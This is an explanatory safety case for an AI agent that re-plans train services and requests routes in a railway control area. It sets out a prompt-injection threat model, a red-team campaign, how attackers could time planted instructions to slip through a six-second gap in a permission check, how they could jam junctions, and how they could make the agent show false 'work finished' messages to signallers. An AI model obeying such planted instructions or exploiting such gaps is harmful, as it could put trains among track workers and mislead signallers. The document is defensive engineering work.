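The railway makes this claim:

> Until 30 June 2027, the agent is safe enough to re-plan services and request routes in the Eastmoor control area without a person approving each request. The chance that its requests send a train into a section that a signaller has closed for track workers is at most one in 1,000 per year, even if outsiders plant instructions in the messages it reads.

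RAIB's *Class investigation into irregularities with protection arrangements during infrastructure engineering work* (2015) found 52 events in two years in which signallers wrongly sent trains into or towards protected sections of Network Rail's lines. If Eastmoor had a hundredth of the network's closures, it would have about one such event every four years. The agent would add less than 0.5 per cent to that rate.

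The claim also needs a threat model, which describes the attackers the claim covers. These attackers can imitate a contractor or take over a real contractor's e-mail account. They know how the agent and its defences work, use the strongest public AI models and can practise on a copy of the agent. About 50 of their attempts reach the live agent each year. They cannot enter the signalling network or alter the record of closed sections, and no signaller is helping them.

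### What the interlocking does not block

An interlocking uses information about track, points, signals and detected trains. It has no information about people on the line unless someone arranges for the signalling to register them.

| Hazard | Does the interlocking block it? |
|---|---|
| Two trains receive conflicting routes | Yes |
| Points move under a train | Yes |
| A train enters a section closed for track workers | Only if extra protection holds the signals at red |
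| A train reaches a farm crossing after the signaller has let a tractor onto it | Usually not |
| An electric train enters a section where engineers have switched off the power | Usually not |
| Trains block one another at a junction | No |

The last hazard can lead staff to work without the interlocking's protection, even though it looks like a nuisance. In December 2017 a freight train broke down near Stockport, and the signaller could not clear the signals for two passenger trains. Under growing pressure, the signaller told both drivers to pass red signals, without realising that this would bring the trains into conflict. One driver stopped in time, and the other train narrowly missed the side of the first. An attacker who used the agent to jam a junction could put staff under the same pressure without requesting any unsafe routes.

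### How signallers close a line today

The example covers short closures, which British railway staff call line blockages. RSSB's *IWA, COSS or PC blocking a line* (2024), part of the railway's rule book, sets out the main steps:

1. The person in charge of the work agrees with the signaller which line to close, for how long, and which signals will stay red.
2. The signaller makes sure that the section is clear of trains and sets those signals to red. The signaller also applies a reminder, a physical or software device that prevents anyone at the controls from setting a route past them.
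3. Staff add further protection whenever possible, and always if the work affects the safety of the line. For instance, a technician can disconnect signalling equipment, or workers can fit a track circuit operating device, which makes the line appear occupied.
4. The signaller gives the person in charge an authority number. Only then may the work start.
5. To reopen the line, the person in charge calls the signaller and quotes the number.

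A closure with additional protection is 100 times safer than relying on an unassisted lookout, according to Network Rail's *Southern region*. But it still depends heavily on people. Of 333 signalling incidents that RAIB analysed in 2020, 178 involved line blockages. In one, a signaller misread signal LR224 as LR244 and closed a section with a train still in it. Five workers got clear two or three seconds before the train passed at 102 mph.

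At Eastmoor, the reminders work in the signaller's control software, but the agent sends its requests directly to the interlocking. A reminder would not stop the agent, so the railway adds a separate check.

### The argument in outline

Five claims support the top claim:

- The interlocking never clears signals for conflicting routes, whatever requests it receives. The evidence is a mathematical proof.
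- A fixed permission check refuses every request from the agent for a route into a closed section. The evidence is an exhaustive test and the records of how engineers built the check.
- The agent has no other way to move a train or reopen a section. The evidence is the network design, and an attack on it by a red team that has all the agent's tools and passwords.
- The agent rarely follows planted instructions. The evidence is an adversarial campaign.
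- Signallers can run the area safely if the agent jams a junction or someone switches it off. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.

The argument also depends on two side-claims: the list of hazards is complete, and track workers are at the locations listed in the closure record.

### Proof for the interlocking

*Why does it fail?* (2026) explains how engineers can prove that an interlocking shows a green signal only when it is safe. They first write the safety rule in general terms, for example that two routes conflict if different trains cannot safely use them at the same time. They then describe one railway's track, signals and routes, and model its interlocking. A program tries to prove that the interlocking always obeys the rule.

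In *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2026) verify the general control logic once, for every layout that meets a stated set of constraints. Engineers at each site then only have to check that their layout meets those constraints. The method worked on industrial railway control systems, in models with tens of thousands of lines of code.

In Cimatti and colleagues' model, anything outside the system may change the inputs between processing cycles, and the safety property must still hold at the end of every cycle. This evidence therefore holds whether a signaller, a confused agent or an attacker chose the requests.

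The proof covers only what is in the model. If the layout data show a set of points in the wrong place, the proof does not apply to the real railway, so engineers have to compare the data with the track. The model also leaves out track workers, so the proof does not cover their safety.

### A fixed check on the agent's requests

The permission check is a short conventional program between the agent and the interlocking. Each request contains only a train number and a route number, so no planted wording can reach the check. The program looks up which sections the route uses and refuses the request if any of them is closed. Signallers can also place a hold on a route before they let a tractor over a crossing or after engineers switch off the power.

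Eastmoor has 240 routes and 180 track sections. Testers close each section in turn and request every route, which takes 43,200 tests. A route is refused if it overlaps even one closed section, so an engineer can confirm from the code that closing several sections at once creates no exceptions.

The agent cannot lift a hold or a reminder, although human signallers sometimes need to. Australian rules published by RailSafe, for example, let signallers temporarily remove a block to set a different route with the same controls. If the agent needs such a route, it has to ask a signaller.

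### The adversarial campaign

Ten testers, in three teams that do not share ideas, have six weeks to make the agent request routes into closed sections. They know the defences, use the strongest public model and may make 500 practice tries on a copy before each attempt that counts. Each attempt uses a different disruption from the area's records. An attempt succeeds if the agent requests the forbidden route, even if the check would refuse the request.

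None of the 300 attempts succeeds. When the testers repeat them on an undefended copy of the agent, 140 succeed, so the attacks can work.

If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the zero-failure bound puts the attack success rate at no more than 1% per attempt, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the attempts are independent and represent real attacks. If the 300 were variations on 20 ideas, they would be closer to 20 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 14%.

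Even the favourable figure is not good enough. If 1% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40% per year

This is about 400 times the limit in the top claim. The testers would need about 150,000 clean attempts to meet that limit with the campaign alone.

### Why the two layers do not multiply

In the first version of the design, the check fails on about one in a thousand demands, where a demand is a request for a route into a closed section. It fails because it uses a copy of the closure record that takes six seconds to update. An average closure lasts 100 minutes, or 6,000 seconds, so a request made at a random moment during a closure has a one in a thousand chance of arriving before the copy is updated.

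The two figures can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. In that case, an attack would get past both layers once in 100,000 attempts, and the chance of a success in 50 attempts a year would be 0.05%, or one year in 2,000, which is well within the limit.

But an attacker can control the timing. The agent reads the live closure record for planning, so an attacker can plant an instruction to request the route as soon as the closure appears. Whenever the agent obeys, the request arrives within the six seconds and the check fails.

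| What the attacker can do | How often the check fails | Success per attempt | Chance of a success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the agent at random moments | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Hit the six-second gap one time in ten | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Hit the gap every time | Always | 1 in 100 | 40% |
| Hit the gap with an instruction the agent reliably follows | Always | Almost always | Almost 100% |

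Both original figures are averages. The check fails once in a thousand demands when requests arrive at random, and the agent obeys at most one planted instruction in a hundred when attacks resemble those the testers used. Neither average applies here, because the attacker chooses when to attack and how to word the instruction.

The railway can close this gap by extending an existing rule. Signallers already withhold the authority number until any additional protection is in place. At Eastmoor, they also wait until the check confirms that it has recorded the closure and that no route is already set into the section. The second condition guards against a mistake that people make without AI. RAIB (2017) investigated incidents at Camden Junction South in which a signaller let workers onto a line he had just routed a train over. The confirmation should appear automatically, because signallers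 told RAIB that the paperwork and reminders for a closure can already take longer than the work itself.

### Assuming that the agent is hostile

Closing one gap does not make the multiplication valid, because an attacker may find another. The final version of the case therefore gives the agent no credit for resisting attacks on closed sections. It assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely and requests a route into every closed section, all day.

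Under that assumption, any dangerous failure of the check could put a train among workers almost at once. To meet the top claim, the check must fail dangerously no more than once in 1,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. That is near the strict end of SIL 2, so the railway specifies SIL 3 to leave a margin. SIL 3 is demanding but ordinary for a signalling supplier, and the established methods suit a program this simple.

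The failure rate covers only accidental failures, so the railway still has to show that nobody can tamper with the check or bypass it. A red team with the agent's tools and passwords tries for two weeks and fails, which is modest evidence by itself. The network design is stronger evidence, because the only cable from the agent's computers to the signalling runs through the check.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, so the campaign is still needed for those. In a second set of 300 attempts, the testers try to jam a junction for at least half an hour, and nine (3%) succeed. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts in a year has a 78% chance of causing at least one jam.

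The railway should therefore expect jams and show that it can handle them safely. Before telling any driver to pass a red signal, a signaller has to press a button that makes the check refuse all the agent's requests. The drills test whether signallers remember to do this under pressure. The rule stops the agent from changing routes while people are working without the interlocking's full protection. It would not have prevented the near miss at Stockport, which involved no agent.

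### The main defeaters

**Workers may be in the wrong place.** This is the most serious defeater, because the check can only protect the section in the record. RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Bookham Tunnel, Surrey* (2026) describes how three workers walked through Bookham Tunnel in April 2025 while the closure covered nearby Mickleham Tunnel, because a planner had confused the two. The planner, the person in charge and a supervisor all checked the documents and missed the mistake, and the signaller did not notice it during the calls. A train came through at 33 mph, and the workers got into alcoves or stood against the wall. The Eastmoor check would not have prevented this, because it would have protected Mickleham Tunnel.

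That train was an ordinary timetabled service, so on a busy line the agent adds little to this danger. It adds more on a quiet line, where workers may expect no trains and the agent may divert several. The railway therefore bars the agent from diverting trains onto any line near a closure unless the workers have fitted a track circuit operating device where they are working. The device makes the line they are actually on appear occupied, even if the paperwork names another place, whereas remote disconnection could repeat the paperwork's mistake.

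The rules allow the device only at authorised locations, and Network Rail notes that it may hold a signal inside the closure at red instead of the one at the entrance. The railway can also measure how often the record is wrong by comparing it with where workers are. It would need to check 2,995 closures without finding an error to support an error rate of at most one in a thousand. If Eastmoor has 5,000 closures a year, auditors could finish in about seven months, before the agent enters service.

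**The check may lose its data.** In 2017 a computer-based signalling system on the Cambrian lines in Wales lost its temporary speed restrictions (RAIB, *Wrong side failures of signalling*, 2023). An empty list of closures could likewise mean that every line is open or that the data are missing. The check therefore needs regular confirmation that the list is complete, and treats every section as closed if that confirmation doesn't arrive. Engineers can test this fully by cutting the connection.

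**The agent may persuade a signaller.** An attacker could make it display a message that the work has finished, and the check does not stop people from acting on that message. The existing rule helps because a signaller reopens a line only when the person in charge calls and quotes the authority number. The agent has no access to those numbers, and the drills include false messages.

**The testers may have missed something.** A better attack could jam junctions far more often than 3% of the time.

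### Who signs for the remaining doubts

Eastmoor's director of operations signs for the residual doubts by name. The project manager may not, because the project manager wants the agent in service. The director accepts that:

- workers may sometimes be outside the closed section, on a line to which the agent diverts a train;
- the figure of 50 attacks a year is a guess, with no records behind it;
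- an unknown attack may cause more or longer jams than the campaign suggests;
- the list of hazards may be incomplete.

Each entry records the evidence the director saw and an event that reopens the decision. For the number of attacks, that event is the tenth confirmed attempt in any month, because that would be well above the assumed rate.

### Events that void the case

Some events remove only part of the evidence, so the response depends on what is left.

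| Event | Evidence it removes | What the railway does |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its filters, or the railway changes the agent's instructions or sources of text | The campaign | Lets the agent make suggestions only, until testers repeat the campaign |
| A much stronger attacking model becomes public | The campaign | Repeats the campaign within four weeks, or limits the agent to suggestions |
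| Engineers change the track, routes or interlocking | The layout check and the 43,200 tests | Switches the agent off in that area until engineers repeat both |
| The agent gains a new tool or connection | The claim that it has no other way to move a train | Switches the agent off and reviews the whole case |
| The agent obeys a planted instruction to enter a closed section, even though the check refuses it | The 1% bound | Lets the agent make suggestions only, while testers study the attack |
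| A train enters a closed section, or workers are found outside one | Unknown until investigators find the cause | Switches the agent off |
| 30 June 2027 arrives | All of it | Switches the agent off unless an assessor has approved a new case |

The refused request is on the list even though nobody was in danger. RAIB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) warns that a lack of serious accidents does not necessarily mean a railway is safe, and that a string of near misses will eventually lead to an accident. The check's log records near misses without relying on anyone to report them.

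Switching the agent off during a disruption is also risky. RAIB found that automatic route setting lets one signaller control much more traffic, but that signallers can feel detached from the work and have extra work when they have to override it. An agent that handles the difficult days would probably make this worse, because signallers would get less practice at them. Eastmoor therefore keeps enough signallers on each shift to run the area by hand, which offsets some of the savings expected from the agent.

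### What a rail assessor could accept today

An assessor could probably accept the proof for the interlocking, because the agent does not change what the interlocking has to do. The permission check is conventional software with a fixed rule, which engineers can develop under existing rail standards. The extra protection for track workers is already in the rule book.

The assessor should treat the campaign as a search for faults and should not accept its 1% as a failure rate, either alone or multiplied by the check's failure rate.

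Jams are the hardest part to judge. No code of practice covers them, and automatic route setting is a poor reference system because it does not read messages from outsiders. The railway would have to estimate the risk explicitly, from a guessed number of attacks and the results of a few drills. A cautious assessor might refuse to approve the full case on that evidence.

The same assessor could approve a smaller deployment, in which the agent would work on a single line with no farm crossings and the check would refuse all its requests whenever any section of that line was closed. Elsewhere in Eastmoor, the agent would only make suggestions, and the check would log every suggestion it would have refused. After a year, the railway would know how often the agent proposes routes into closed sections when nobody is attacking it, which it could not learn from the campaign.
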